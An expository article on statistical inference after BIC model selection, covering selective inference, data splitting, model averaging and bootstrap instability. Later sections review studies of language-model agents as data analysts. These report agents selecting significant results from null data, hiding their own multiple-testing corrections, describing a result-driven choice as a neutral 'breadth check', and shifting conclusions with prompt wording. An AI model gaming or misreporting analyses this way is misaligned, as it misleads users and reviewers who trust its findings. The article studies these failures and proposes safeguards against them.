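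Chatfield (1995), in *Model Uncertainty, Data Mining and Statistical Inference*, argued that uncertainty about the model is likely to be more serious than the sources of uncertainty statisticians usually study, and that ignoring it makes prediction intervals too narrow. He recommended resampling, model averaging and collecting more data, but saw no simple, general theoretical fix.

### Why consistent selection does not solve the problem

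Leeb and Pötscher (2005) argue in *Model Selection and Inference* that selection can do harm even in large samples, although BIC is consistent. Their argument has four steps.

1. For any fixed true parameter values, a consistent criterion almost always picks the smallest correct model once the sample is large enough.
2. For those values, the estimates after selection eventually behave as if the analyst had known the right model from the start, so ordinary intervals look safe.
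3. The sample size this requires depends on the parameter values. Smaller effects need more data, and no sample size is enough for every possible effect.
4. At any given sample size, there are therefore parameter values for which ordinary intervals are badly wrong, and the analyst does not know whether the true values are among them.

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the slope of x and uses BIC to decide whether to include a second variable w, which has a correlation of 0.7 with x. If the model omits w, the estimated slope of x includes part of w's effect. When w has an expected z of 2, this shifts the estimate by 1.96 standard errors, and the smaller model's 95% interval contains the true slope half the time. BIC omits w in 56% of samples of 100, so the selected model's interval contains the true slope in about 70% of samples.

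For this particular effect of w, coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true value) rises to 90% with 400 observations and 95% with 1,600. But the lowest coverage over all possible effects of w falls from 70% with 100 observations to 49% with 10,000 and about one-third with a million, again because BIC's threshold rises with the sample size.

Leeb and Pötscher (2006) proved in *Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?* that no method can estimate the distribution of the estimates after selection with reasonable accuracy for all parameter values at once, even in large samples and within a small range of values. This is a problem for an analyst who wants to build intervals from that distribution. The distribution changes sharply between parameter values that are hard to distinguish reliably from the data. In the example, coverage is 94% if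 w has no effect and 70% if its expected z is 2, and 100 observations are often too few to distinguish the two cases.

*Confidence Sets Based on Sparse Estimators Are Necessarily Large* (2007) concerns estimators that set some coefficients to exactly zero, including those computed after consistent model selection. Confidence intervals based on these estimators can have guaranteed coverage for all parameter values, but only if they are much wider than ordinary intervals.

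### Simultaneous intervals

Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, begin by redefining what a slope in a selected model estimates. They treat the slope of x in a model that omits w as a quantity in its own right, the difference in the outcome associated with x without adjusting for w. In their example, a survey finds that younger people are less likely to buy a gadget overall but more likely to at any given income. Both slopes for age are correct, one for the overall difference and the other for the difference among people with the same income.

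Under this definition, the ordinary interval in the example with w contains its target about 95% of the time. The whole shortfall in coverage came from treating the smaller model's slope as if it were adjusted for w. The redefinition is suitable for describing an association, but not for estimating a causal effect that requires adjusting for w.

With 20 predictors, the possible models contain more than ten million distinct coefficients. Berk and colleagues make the confidence intervals wide enough that, with 95% probability, they all contain their coefficients. The interval for any selected coefficient is then valid whether an algorithm chose the model, the analyst chose it from plots, or someone changed it afterwards, even if every candidate model is wrong.

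Each interval is the estimate plus or minus K standard errors. *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research*, a 2020 simulation study, notes that software has to approximate K by simulation. With 20 uncorrelated predictors and a known noise variance, K is about 3.0 instead of 1.96, which makes the intervals 54% wider. K can be larger with correlated predictors, up to about 5.6. As the number of predictors p grows, K increases at a rate between √(ln p) and √p. The simulations are practical for up to about 20 predictors. The method also assumes normal errors with equal variance and an independent estimate of that variance.

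The coverage guarantee averages over all samples, including those in which the right candidate was selected. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a set of candidates in which only one had a real effect, four standard errors from zero, and widened the 90% intervals to allow for the number of candidates. The selected candidate's interval contained its true effect in 98% of datasets overall, but in only 81% of those in which the wrong candidate was selected.

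### Conditional intervals

Conditional selective inference instead requires the stated coverage among samples that lead to the same selection. In the two-model example, an estimate passes the threshold of 10 only if it is more than 3.82 standard errors from zero. The software therefore cuts the values closer to zero out of the estimate's normal distribution. The interval contains every slope for which the observed estimate would not be extreme under this truncated distribution. The table compares the resulting 95% intervals, in standard errors.

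| Method | Estimate of 4.2 | Estimate of 6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval | 2.2 to 6.2 | 4.0 to 8.0 |
| Simultaneous, 20 uncorrelated predictors | 1.2 to 7.2 | 3.0 to 9.0 |
| Conditional on a BIC lead above 10 | −0.2 to 5.9 | 3.7 to 8.0 |

An estimate of 4.2 corresponds to a BIC lead of 13, yet its conditional interval includes zero. The method conditions on the estimate passing the threshold, so it uses only the distance beyond the threshold. Most of the evidence for a non-zero slope came from passing the threshold at all, so an interval that includes zero here does not mean that the slope is probably zero.

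Conditional intervals are much wider when the selected result only narrowly beats the next best. For example, if software picks the largest of several estimates, and the largest is 4.2 standard errors above zero while the second largest is 4.1, the conditional interval for the largest runs from about −33 to 5.2. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that such intervals are infinitely wide on average. Adding a little random noise to the data before selection, and accounting for it afterwards, makes them much shorter.

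Conditional inference also needs an exact description of the selection rule, and statisticians have to work out the mathematics for each new rule, as they have for several methods, including regression trees and clustering. Neither an analyst's unrecorded exploration nor an agent's open-ended search has such a description. However, in *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) estimate the effect of an agent's selection by replaying it on subsamples.

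### Splitting the data

The simplest remedy is to choose the model on one part of the data and estimate it on the rest. Ordinary confidence intervals from the second part are valid no matter how the analyst searched the first, as long as the observations are independent.

Splitting the 100 observations in half leaves less information for both selection and estimation. The expected z falls from 2 to 1.4 in each half, so BIC adds the predictor in 29% of samples instead of 44%, and favors it by at least 10 points in 1% instead of 3%. The estimate from the second half is correct on average, but its interval is 41% wider than one from the full data.

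The result also depends on the split. *Post-selection Inference in Regression Models for Group Testing Data*, a 2025 paper, reports that when nearly all outcomes are the same, the selected variables "can vary wildly" from one split to another. Comparing its method with data splitting required trying many splits to find one that selected the same model as the full data. Trying splits until one gives the desired result would be a form of selection.

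Sometimes the second part of the data has no information about the selected quantity. In a simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, a regression tree divided 200 observations into groups, and some groups contained no observations from the second part. Data thinning avoids this problem by using random noise to split each observation into two independent pieces, one for selection and one for estimation. For normal data, the method requires a known noise variance.

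### Averaging with BIC weights

Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, objected to choosing one model and then proceeding as if it were known to be correct. Model averaging keeps all the candidates and weights their estimates. If every model has the same prior probability, the BIC weight of model i is

wᵢ = exp(−BICᵢ/2) / Σⱼ exp(−BICⱼ/2)

In the original example, the predictor model led by 4.4 BIC points and its slope was three standard errors from zero. Its weight is 0.9, and the constant-only model, whose slope is zero, has a weight of 0.1. The averaged slope is therefore 2.7 standard errors from zero. Its uncertainty is 1.3 standard errors instead of 1 because it includes the disagreement between the two models.

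At an expected z of 2 and 100 observations, model averaging lowers the expected prediction loss from 2.73 under BIC selection to 1.95, but always including the predictor gives a loss of only 1. Lukacs and colleagues report that intervals from their AIC-weighted averaging estimator reached the stated coverage, while stepwise selection did poorly.

However, averaging has almost no effect when the selected model has a large BIC lead. At a lead of 10, the predictor model has a weight of 99.3%, so the averaged slope is less than 1% smaller than the selected one, and an estimate that was 2.1 times too large remains so. A prior under which slopes are typically around two standard errors would shrink an estimate of 4.2 standard errors to about 3.4, but BIC's implied prior is much wider.

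The weights also depend on the candidate set. They always sum to 1, so wrong models share all the weight if the set contains nothing better, as in the coin example. Two models with equal BIC get half the weight each, but adding nine near-copies of the first gives that group 91%. Copas and Eguchi point to a further assumption, that inferences from a model that fits the data acceptably will be sound. Averaging depends on it as much as selection does.

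### How often the winner changes

Rerunning the selection on resampled data shows how easily a different model could have been selected. In 2012 Preacher and Merkle studied structural equation models, which link measured variables to unobserved traits. They found that rankings by information criteria could vary greatly from one sample to the next, and that larger samples did not necessarily reduce this instability. In 2017 Lubke and colleagues used simulations to test a bootstrap remedy, which records how often each model is selected across resampled datasets. These selection rates gave useful information beyond the size of the AIC or BIC difference.

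Silverman and colleagues applied the bootstrap to estimates of hidden populations. They resampled each dataset 1,000 times and chose the model by BIC each time. They got the same model as on the original data in only 15% to 38% of the resamples, depending on the dataset.

In one dataset, four lists together named 4,400 people killed in the Kosovo conflict, and the selected model gave an estimate of 10,356 Kosovar Albanian deaths in total. Silverman and colleagues found a 95% interval of 9,100 to 12,000 when they kept that model fixed, but 6,900 to 18,000, almost four times as wide, when they repeated the selection in every resample. In a smaller dataset on Korean women forced into sexual exploitation, repeating the selection raised the upper limit from 248 to 349.

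Repeating the search on every resample takes a lot of computation. With five lists there are 6,893 models, so 1,000 resamples require almost seven million fits. Silverman and colleagues reduced this by refitting only the models that scored best on the original data. For Kosovo, refitting the ten best of the 113 models gave the same interval, to the nearest hundred, as refitting all of them.

A faster search can change the estimate. On British data about victims of human trafficking, fitting every model gave an estimate of 25,311, while a stepwise search from the simplest model stopped at a model that gave 12,262. Restarting the search from five random models gave nearly the same result as fitting every model. Resampling with a search that always starts from the same model would not have revealed this difference, and the interval would have been too narrow.

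These bootstrap intervals are more realistic than ones that ignore selection, but they have no exact guarantee. Leeb and Pötscher's impossibility result also applies to the bootstrap, and duplicated observations in the bootstrap samples can exaggerate the instability of model selection.

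## How language-model agents behave as analysts

Most experiments on agents as data analysts record p-values or verdicts, not BIC, so applying their results to a BIC threshold is an inference. When two nested models differ by one parameter, the p-value and the BIC lead both depend on the same likelihood-ratio statistic. An agent that reports the smallest p-value from a set of such tests on the same rows is therefore also reporting the largest BIC lead, so its habits of searching, choosing and disclosing should carry over to a pipeline that uses BIC.

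Error rates measured at p < 0.05 should not carry over to a required BIC lead of 10, which is a much stricter standard. With 2,000 observations, for example, a lead of 10 requires a p-value below about 0.00003.

### A search for return predictors

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave four agents 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight candidate predictors. Each agent could make up to 40 calls to run code or log a specification, and then reported whether its model would forecast better than the average of past returns. Each sample had at most one real predictor, and 110 of the 350 samples had none.

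For comparison, Liu ran a separate regression on each of the eight predictors and another on the average return over the previous 12 months, then adjusted the nine p-values with Holm's method, a standard correction for multiple tests. In the table, a weak signal is a predictor that explains 1% of the variation in returns. The last two columns cover every sample in which the agent reported success.

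| Analyst | Reports success, null data | Reports success, weak signal | Average stated probability of success | Share of those models that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | 59% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% | 69% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% | 66% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% | 54% | 8% |
| Corrected test | 8% | 56% | | |

Opus and Terra found more real signals than the test, but only because they accepted weaker evidence. Liu relaxed the test to match each agent's false-positive rate. The three commercial agents' detection rates then ranged from 10 percentage points below the test's to 11 above, and every interval for the difference included zero. Qwen3-32B, the open-weight model, did clearly worse than the test.

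Liu set no significance level, so the false-positive rates reflect how much evidence each agent required on its own. The corrected test requires a p-value below about 0.0056 for its strongest predictor, which corresponds to a BIC lead of about 1 with 700 observations. An uncorrected 5% rule corresponds to a BIC lead of about −2.7 and would have flagged at least one of the eight predictors in 51% of the 80 null samples that Liu used for matching. The agents' rates lie between those of the two rules, so the agents were about as permissive as a pipeline with a BIC threshold somewhere between −2.7 and 1.

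A fixed BIC rule applied by ordinary code would have been stricter. If the nine variables were independent, selecting any variable with a BIC lead would give a false positive in about 9% of null samples and detect the weak signal about 54% of the time, close to the corrected test. Requiring a lead of 10 would cut these rates to 0.04% and 8%.

Agents did not always reach the same verdict when run repeatedly on identical data. Liu ran each agent three times on each of 20 null samples, and all three verdicts matched on 80% of the samples for Opus, 85% for Sol, 70% for Terra and 45% for Qwen3-32B. A single agent verdict is therefore partly random, whereas fixed code computes the same BIC each time it runs on the same data.

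### How instructions change the evidence threshold

Liu then added one sentence to the instructions for the three commercial agents, telling them to report success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, taking into account every specification they had evaluated. Liu also reran Sol and Terra without the sentence, in case OpenAI had changed the models in the meantime.

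| Agent | False positives without the rule | False positives with it | Detection without the rule | Detection with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

The sentence nearly eliminated false positives, but Sol and Terra found fewer signals than a corrected test with a 1% false-positive rate, which would find about 25% of them. Opus found about as many as a test with the same false-positive rate as Opus, which would find 39%. It is unclear whether the sentence keeps Opus's false-positive rate to 5%, because the interval for that rate extends to 8%.

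The sentence gives a significance level but no test, so each agent decided for itself how to account for its search. An instruction such as "report only models that lead by 10" probably leaves agents similar discretion unless code computes the lead and applies the rule.

In a separate experiment, Liu changed only what the instructions said about earlier research. One version added that prior research indicated a real signal, and another added that forecasting was very unlikely to work. Each agent analysed the same 160 samples, some of which contained a signal, under all three versions.

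| Agent | Reports success, sceptical wording | Neutral | Optimistic wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

The simulated returns in this experiment sometimes repeated, and some of Terra's models exploited the repeats. Liu recoded those runs in the way least favourable to an effect of wording, which reduced the gap between Terra's results under optimistic and sceptical wording from 53 points to 42.

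An agent's conclusion can reasonably depend in part on how the request is worded. A Bayesian analyst who hears that earlier studies found a signal should raise the prior odds, and the same data then justify a more confident conclusion. But the agent returns a single verdict, so the user cannot tell how much of it comes from the data and how much from the wording. A BIC difference has the advantage of not changing with the wording, as long as the candidate set stays the same.

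### Verdicts that change while the estimates do not

In the 2026 Stanford working paper *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues also studied how agents respond to prompting. P-hacking means searching for an analysis that gives a significant result.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, measured separately how a prompt affects an agent's estimates and how it affects its conclusions. They tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 research teams had already studied with one shared dataset. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, each analysed the data 20 times under each of three prompts. The first was neutral. The second told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and favoured tougher immigration laws. The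 third told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

| Prompt | Claude Code runs that support the hypothesis | Codex runs that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Instruction to select supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The third prompt reversed Claude Code's usual conclusion but hardly changed its estimates. On average, the share of a run's estimates that were negative and significant rose only from 19% to 26%, and the intervals overlapped. Checking the regressions alone would therefore have missed the change in the conclusion.

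Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, such as a minimum number of significant coefficients. Under the third prompt only eight did, and 18 of the 20 runs supported the hypothesis, including at least ten of the 12 without a rule. Missing rules do not fully explain the change, because at least six of the eight runs with a rule also supported the hypothesis, while no run with a rule did under the neutral prompt. Some runs loosened their criteria, including one that counted how many effects pointed in the expected direction, whether or not they were significant. Writing a rule into the plan is therefore not enough if the agent also interprets it.

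A BIC threshold is the same kind of decision rule. It constrains the report only if the conclusion the user reads follows from the computed BIC difference.

### Asked for a compelling finding

Gunsilius and colleagues put agents under mild pressure to find something. They simulated 100 randomised trials of an employment programme, each with 2,000 participants, and set every effect to zero. They told the agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" for its next study, and invited it to compare outcomes, follow-up points and groups of participants. They also told it to discuss the exploratory nature of the finding. The documentation fixed the type of regression and standard error.

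| Agent | Null datasets with a significant headline finding | Median number of tests reported | Significant findings with the agent's own correction | Significant findings that the report's opening says fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 58% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 100% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 100% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 96% | 54% |

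The trials measured nine outcomes at two follow-up points, which gives 18 tests. If those tests were independent, at least one would be significant in 60% of null datasets, so an agent could reach Opus's rate without examining any subgroups. Reaching Luna's rate requires a wider search. Opus reported the most tests but the fewest significant headline results, so how strongly an agent selects does not depend only on how many tests it runs.

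Luna behaved similarly on real data. Gunsilius and colleagues took three published randomised studies and either shuffled the treatment or invented one, so that there was no true effect. Luna reported a significant result in 97% of 102 datasets.

Requiring a BIC lead of 10 would prevent most of these false findings. With 2,000 observations and 312 independent tests, at least one irrelevant effect would have a positive BIC lead in about 84% of datasets, and a lead of at least 10 in less than 1%. This protection weakens as the number of tests grows, and an agent that can also redefine the outcome or drop observations has more ways to reach the threshold.

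In another experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues used Card and Krueger's 1994 dataset on 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, collected before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. They asked the agent for the most statistically compelling analysis it could justify, then reran the agent on random subsamples. Luna chose its original analysis in 12.6% of the subsamples where that analysis was at least as significant as it had been on the full data, and in 7.2% of the rest. The agents gained significance mostly through how they measured employment and whether they adjusted for restaurant chain. They chose each option at least twice as often when it gave the lowest p-value.

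This selection is hard to detect from any one report. A second model judged 98.5% of Luna's analyses on these subsamples to be methodologically sound, and each may well be sound on its own. The bias comes from the agent's choice of which sound analysis to report, so a review of the final code will not reveal it.

An agent can also select an analysis based on its result but describe the choice as something else. On survey data about immigration, Luna fitted the same regression to six welfare questions and led with the one that had "the clearest negative estimate". Earlier in its log, Luna had described these regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". Across subsamples, Luna's probability of choosing this analysis was 2.4 times its overall rate when the result was as significant as the original.

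### Why an agent's own correction is not enough

Agents often notice that they have run many tests and correct for them (see the third column of results in the table on null trials). However, the headline p-value they returned was never the corrected one, and the corrected value appeared in the opening of the report for only 7% to 25% of significant findings. A user or program that reads only the headline number would miss the correction.

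The deeper problem is that, as in any open-ended search, nobody can list in advance every analysis the agent might report. Agents count only the tests they happened to run, and that number depends on the data. On the full restaurant dataset, Sol counted 26 specifications and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70 to account for them. Its count ranged from 6 to 194 on subsamples, and from 12 to 1,252 in 200 runs with shuffled state labels. In 25% to 36% of its reruns on subsamples, Sol chose an analysis that was not among the original 26.

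The same uncertainty affects the 2 ln m correction to a BIC lead, where m is the number of candidates. The correction is 3.6 points for 6 candidates, 6.5 for 26 and 10.5 for 194, so a lead of 10 could fall to 6.4 or to −0.5 depending on how many tests the agent recorded.

Corrections based on the agent's list can also be too strict. In 49 simulated trials with a real effect on employment, Sol reported the same analysis every time. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 trials and made no correction in the other nine. It kept 30 of the 49 real effects, while a correction based on how strongly the agent selects kept 39.

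### When agents do not select on results

On the restaurant data, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5's choice of analysis did not depend on the result. It chose its original analysis in 90.2% of the subsamples where that analysis looked favourable and in 90.4% of the others. It declined to lead with the most compelling result in 97% of its reruns. In the original run it wrote that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence".

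Sonnet named Card and Krueger in 19% of the reruns, so it might have recognised the dataset. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore disguised the variables, places and dates and ran the experiment again. Sonnet still showed no sign of selection, although it named the original researchers in 11% of runs.

Yet the same model reported a significant headline in 74% of the null trials. The difference may come from the prompts. The restaurant prompt openly asked for the most statistically compelling result, which resembles a request for p-hacking, while the trial prompt asked for a compelling and defensible finding. The experiments do not test this explanation. Whatever the reason, a model's restraint on one task is weak evidence that it will show restraint on another.

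Other attempts to steer agents have also mostly failed. Codex's verdicts barely changed when Alizadeh and colleagues told it to select supporting results. The stated belief raised Claude Code's supportive verdicts only from two to five in 20, which could be chance. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that assigned agents pro- or anti-immigration personas. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 agents with the anti-immigration persona found significant negative effects, and nine of 19 with the pro-immigration persona found significant positive ones. With the newer Sonnet 5.5 and Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona. Luna nevertheless selected heavily on significance in the null trials, so a model that resists a political prompt may still favour results with low p-values.

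### Many agents on one dataset

Agents with no incentive to favour a result can still disagree because they measure different things. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same ten years of trading records for a large US stock fund and asked each one whether six features of the market had changed over time.

For example, agents disagreed about how daily trading volume had changed mostly because they measured it differently. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 5% a year. Agents that used the same measure agreed closely, and the choice of measure explained 95% of the variation in the estimates.

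The two versions of Claude in the experiment also tended to measure market efficiency differently. All 50 Opus 4.6 agents used variance ratios, which compare price movements over different time spans, while 87 of the 100 Sonnet 4.6 agents used autocorrelation, which measures how strongly successive returns are related. All 150 agents estimated change by fitting a linear trend, whereas human teams in a similar experiment most often compared one period with the next. Running one model many times therefore explores a narrower set of analyses than the number of runs suggests.

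BIC cannot be used to settle a disagreement over whether to model dollar volume or share volume, because these are different outcomes and the likelihoods of their models are not comparable. If a pipeline prompts an agent for the best model of "trading volume", it leaves the most important choice, which outcome to model, to the agent before any score is computed.

After two AI reviewers gave written feedback, 42% of agents changed a measure, but the estimates remained about as spread out as before. Gao and Xiao then showed every agent the five highest-rated reports. Estimates moved much closer together on some questions and further apart on two others. On trading volume, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement among agents that have seen the same examples may therefore reflect imitation rather than independent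 support for a result.

### Choosing among fitted candidates

A pipeline can also ask the agent to choose between models it has already fitted. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined this choice with 118 problems from six sciences. In the real-data part of the benchmark, an agent proposes formulas, fits them and submits one. Its score for prediction on held-out data is 0.5 if the formula predicts as well as the best published one and 1 if it predicts perfectly.

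For problems with a single set of parameters, Huang and colleagues scored every formula an agent tried, not only the one it submitted. For GPT-5.4-mini, the best formula scored 0.14 higher on average than the submitted one. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was 0.03 to 0.04. Several models' best formulas had similar scores, but their submitted formulas had very different ones, so weaker agents often failed at choosing a good formula rather than proposing one. The gap somewhat overstates their mistakes, because the best of many held-out scores is partly luck and no agent could see those scores.

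Huang and colleagues then had GPT-5.4-mini run each problem several times and choose among its own final formulas. Increasing the number of runs from five to 20 raised the score of the best available formula by 4.5 points out of 100, but raised the score of the chosen formula by less than 2. The formulas were compared on predictive fit and scientific validity. In groups of five, 60% of the chosen formulas were worse than another candidate on one measure and no better on the other, so a trade-off between the two cannot explain those choices. The result comes from one fairly weak model, and the smaller gaps for GPT-6 and Opus 5.5 suggest that stronger models would choose better.

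Replacing the agent's judgement with a measure of fit would fix only part of the problem. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in predictive fit, the better-fitting one was also more scientifically valid only 54% of the time, counting ties as half. On a nuclear physics problem, one agent's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist. BIC would not detect that error, since it only weighs fit against the number of parameters.

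Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, compared an agent's choice of formula with a numerical program's choice. For each of 217 simulated problems, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed 11 formulas after seeing ten observations, and the researchers added the true formula. Opus then picked one of the 12, given 20 observations. The program estimated each formula's marginal likelihood by sampling from its parameters and picked the formula with the highest estimate.

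| Type of problem | Opus picks the true formula | Highest marginal likelihood picks it |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme reactions | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| Ecological and statistical processes | 18.5% | 63.0% |
| Forces and motion | 50.0% | 83.3% |
| Altered physical laws | 90.0% | 78.6% |
| All 217 problems | 79.3% | 84.8% |

The computed choice was right in 12 more cases than Opus's, but Opus did better on two of the four types. The computation helped most where Opus chose badly. When the same program estimated the parameters for both, the computed choices had 42% lower prediction error than Opus's, averaged across the four types.

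The true formula was always among the candidates, which favoured the computation. In three of the four types, neither side had an advantage in background knowledge, because Yuh and colleagues removed the variable names and scientific context that Opus could have used. The marginal likelihood depends on the priors, which the program set by fixed rules. Yuh and colleagues did not test BIC, which can be a poor approximation to the marginal likelihood with only 20 observations, so a pipeline that used BIC to overrule the agent might gain less.

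## Checks and corrections for a delegated choice

When code computes BIC and picks the model, the candidate set, the definition of the sample size n, the length of the search and the fit of the selected model still need separate safeguards. The first of these safeguards apply before anyone has seen the data.

### Fixing the plan in advance

The cheapest safeguard is a written plan. For a BIC pipeline, it should fix four things:

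- the aim, prediction or identification, which determines the criterion;
- the candidate set, or the rules by which the software builds it;
- the definitions of n and k, the rows that every candidate will use, and the scale of the outcome;
- the lead that a winner needs, and what the pipeline reports when no model reaches it.

Each item removes a choice that someone could otherwise make after seeing the results. In the earlier example of 40 people with 100 trials each, the BIC difference was 10.6 when n was the number of people and 1.4 when it was the total number of trials, so an analyst who defines n afterwards can choose the conclusion.

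The plan also has to cover the agent. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a template for experiments in which a language model's outputs are the data. Researchers register the prompts, the settings that control text generation, the rules for discarding invalid outputs, and the rule for choosing the model. They do this before the model for the final test exists, because a prompt tuned to get a result from one model may not get it from the next. The same details matter when an agent is the analyst, since a provider may change the model it offers under a given name. Liu reran two of the agents for this reason.

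A plan cannot improve a poor candidate set. A rule written in prose can also be read loosely, as happened in the Claude Code runs that wrote down a criterion and then met it too easily. Code that applies the rule leaves less room for interpretation. The main drawback is lost flexibility. Gunsilius and colleagues note that a fully specified analysis avoids the selection problem but gives up the open-ended exploration that makes agents useful.

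### Recording every candidate

The pipeline should log every model it tries during fitting, including those that fail. Any correction for the number of candidates requires the full count, and readers can see from the log whether the selected model was, for example, the fortieth one tried.

The software has to record each command as it runs, because the final script omits most of the search. When Gunsilius and colleagues replayed an agent on the restaurant data, 97.9% of the runs estimated something before writing any script file. The record should also include failed fits. In the search for alternatives to the standard cosmology, Alexander and colleagues obtained an acceptable initial fit for only 2,570 of 8,000 proposals. Most of the others failed for numerical reasons, such as a solver that could not find valid starting conditions, so Alexander and colleagues treat those failures as limits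 of the search, not as evidence against the theories.

A log is easy to keep, but, like the agents' own test counts, it leaves out analyses the agent would have tried on different data. GPT-6.1-Sol's replays on the restaurant data produced 129 distinct analyses. Correcting for all of them would be far too strict, since multiplying the original p-value of 0.027 by 38 already gives more than 1.

### Testing the winner against the data

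BIC only ranks the candidates, so the pipeline needs a separate test of fit. A posterior predictive check assesses whether the winning model could have produced data like those observed.

1. Draw parameter values from the winner's posterior distribution, which describes the values that remain plausible given the data.
2. Simulate a dataset of the original size from those values.
3. Compute a test statistic that measures misfit.
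4. Repeat many times, and find the share of simulated datasets whose misfit is at least as large as the observed one.

A share near 0 means the model rarely produces so much misfit. A share near 1 means the model follows the data more closely than it should, which suggests overfitting or a wrong description of the noise.

Inglis and colleagues applied this check to 19 brightness series from four flares, using two statistics. One sums the squared relative gaps between the observed spectrum and the model. The other is the largest ratio of observed to predicted power, which is sensitive to a narrow peak. In 12 of the series, one model had a BIC lead of more than 10 points. In four of those 12, the share of simulated spectra with more misfit than the real one was below 0.05 or above 0.95 on at least one statistic. The clearest case was a giant flare on the star YZ Canis Minoris. The plain power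 law had a BIC lead of 15.6 points over the model with an oscillation, but at least 99.8% of the simulated spectra had more misfit than the real one on both statistics. Inglis and colleagues concluded that some untested model might describe the flare better.

The check detects only the kinds of misfit that its statistic measures. In the flare that AFINO ranked highest, the flat noise floor dominated the average and hid the misfit near the pulsation. The check is also lenient, because it tests the model on the same data used to fit its parameters. It requires sampling and simulation, but a pipeline only has to run it on the selected model.

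Residual tests take little computation. If successive residuals from 100 observations have a correlation of 0.3, the Ljung–Box test, a standard test for leftover correlation, gives a p-value of about 0.002. The model has missed some dependence, and its BIC treats correlated observations as independent. Adding candidates until one passes such a test extends the search, so the final model needs a new check on fresh data.

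### Testing whether the pipeline can recover the truth

Model recovery tests whether the pipeline can distinguish between its candidate models, which a good fit does not show. Wilson and Collins (2019) describe the test in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. The analyst simulates data from each candidate, runs the selection on every simulated dataset, and tabulates which model wins in a confusion matrix. This matrix gives the probability that each model wins when a given model is true. A user with real data needs the reverse, the probability that each model is true when a given model has won. Bayes' theorem converts the confusion matrix into a table of these probabilities, which Wilson and Collins call the inversion matrix.

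The table does this for the constant-only and predictor models with 100 observations. When the slope is real, its expected z is 2.

| | Any BIC lead | BIC lead above 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor wins when the slope is zero | 3.2% | 0.013% |
| Predictor wins when the slope is real | 44% | 3% |
| Slope is real when the predictor wins, at even prior odds | 93% | 99.6% |
| Slope is real when the predictor wins, if 1 in 100 predictors matters | 12% | 72% |
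| Slope is zero when the constant-only model wins, at even prior odds | 63% | 51% |

The last row shows a weakness of the strict threshold. If a pipeline requires a lead of 10 and otherwise returns the constant-only model, getting that model gives almost no information.

Recovery tests often find pairs of models that the data cannot separate. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* compared 12 models of why people perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time than they are. AIC generally distinguished the Bayesian models from the others, but it separated two groups of Bayesian models less well. If the winner on real data comes from one of those groups, its lead over the other group is weak evidence that it is the better model.

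The results also depend on the parameter values in the simulation, because small effects are harder to recover than large ones. *The value of confidence*, a study of learning without feedback, therefore simulated 250 datasets at every point on a grid of parameter values and computed the probabilities in both directions. With five values per parameter, a model with four parameters would need 156,250 datasets, and the software would have to fit every candidate to each one. Even perfect recovery covers only the candidates in the set, and Wilson and Collins stress that infinitely many other models remain outside the comparison.

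### Setting the threshold from null data

Recovery tests simulate data from each candidate model in turn. The pipeline needs many datasets that contain no effect to measure how large a BIC lead the search produces by chance.

1. Create a null dataset by simulating from the simplest model, or by shuffling the outcomes among the rows.
2. Run the whole pipeline on it, including the search, any restarts and any filters, and record the winner's BIC lead over the simplest model.
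3. Repeat this for, say, 1,000 null datasets.
4. To hold false selections to 1%, set the threshold at the lead that only 1% of the null runs exceed.

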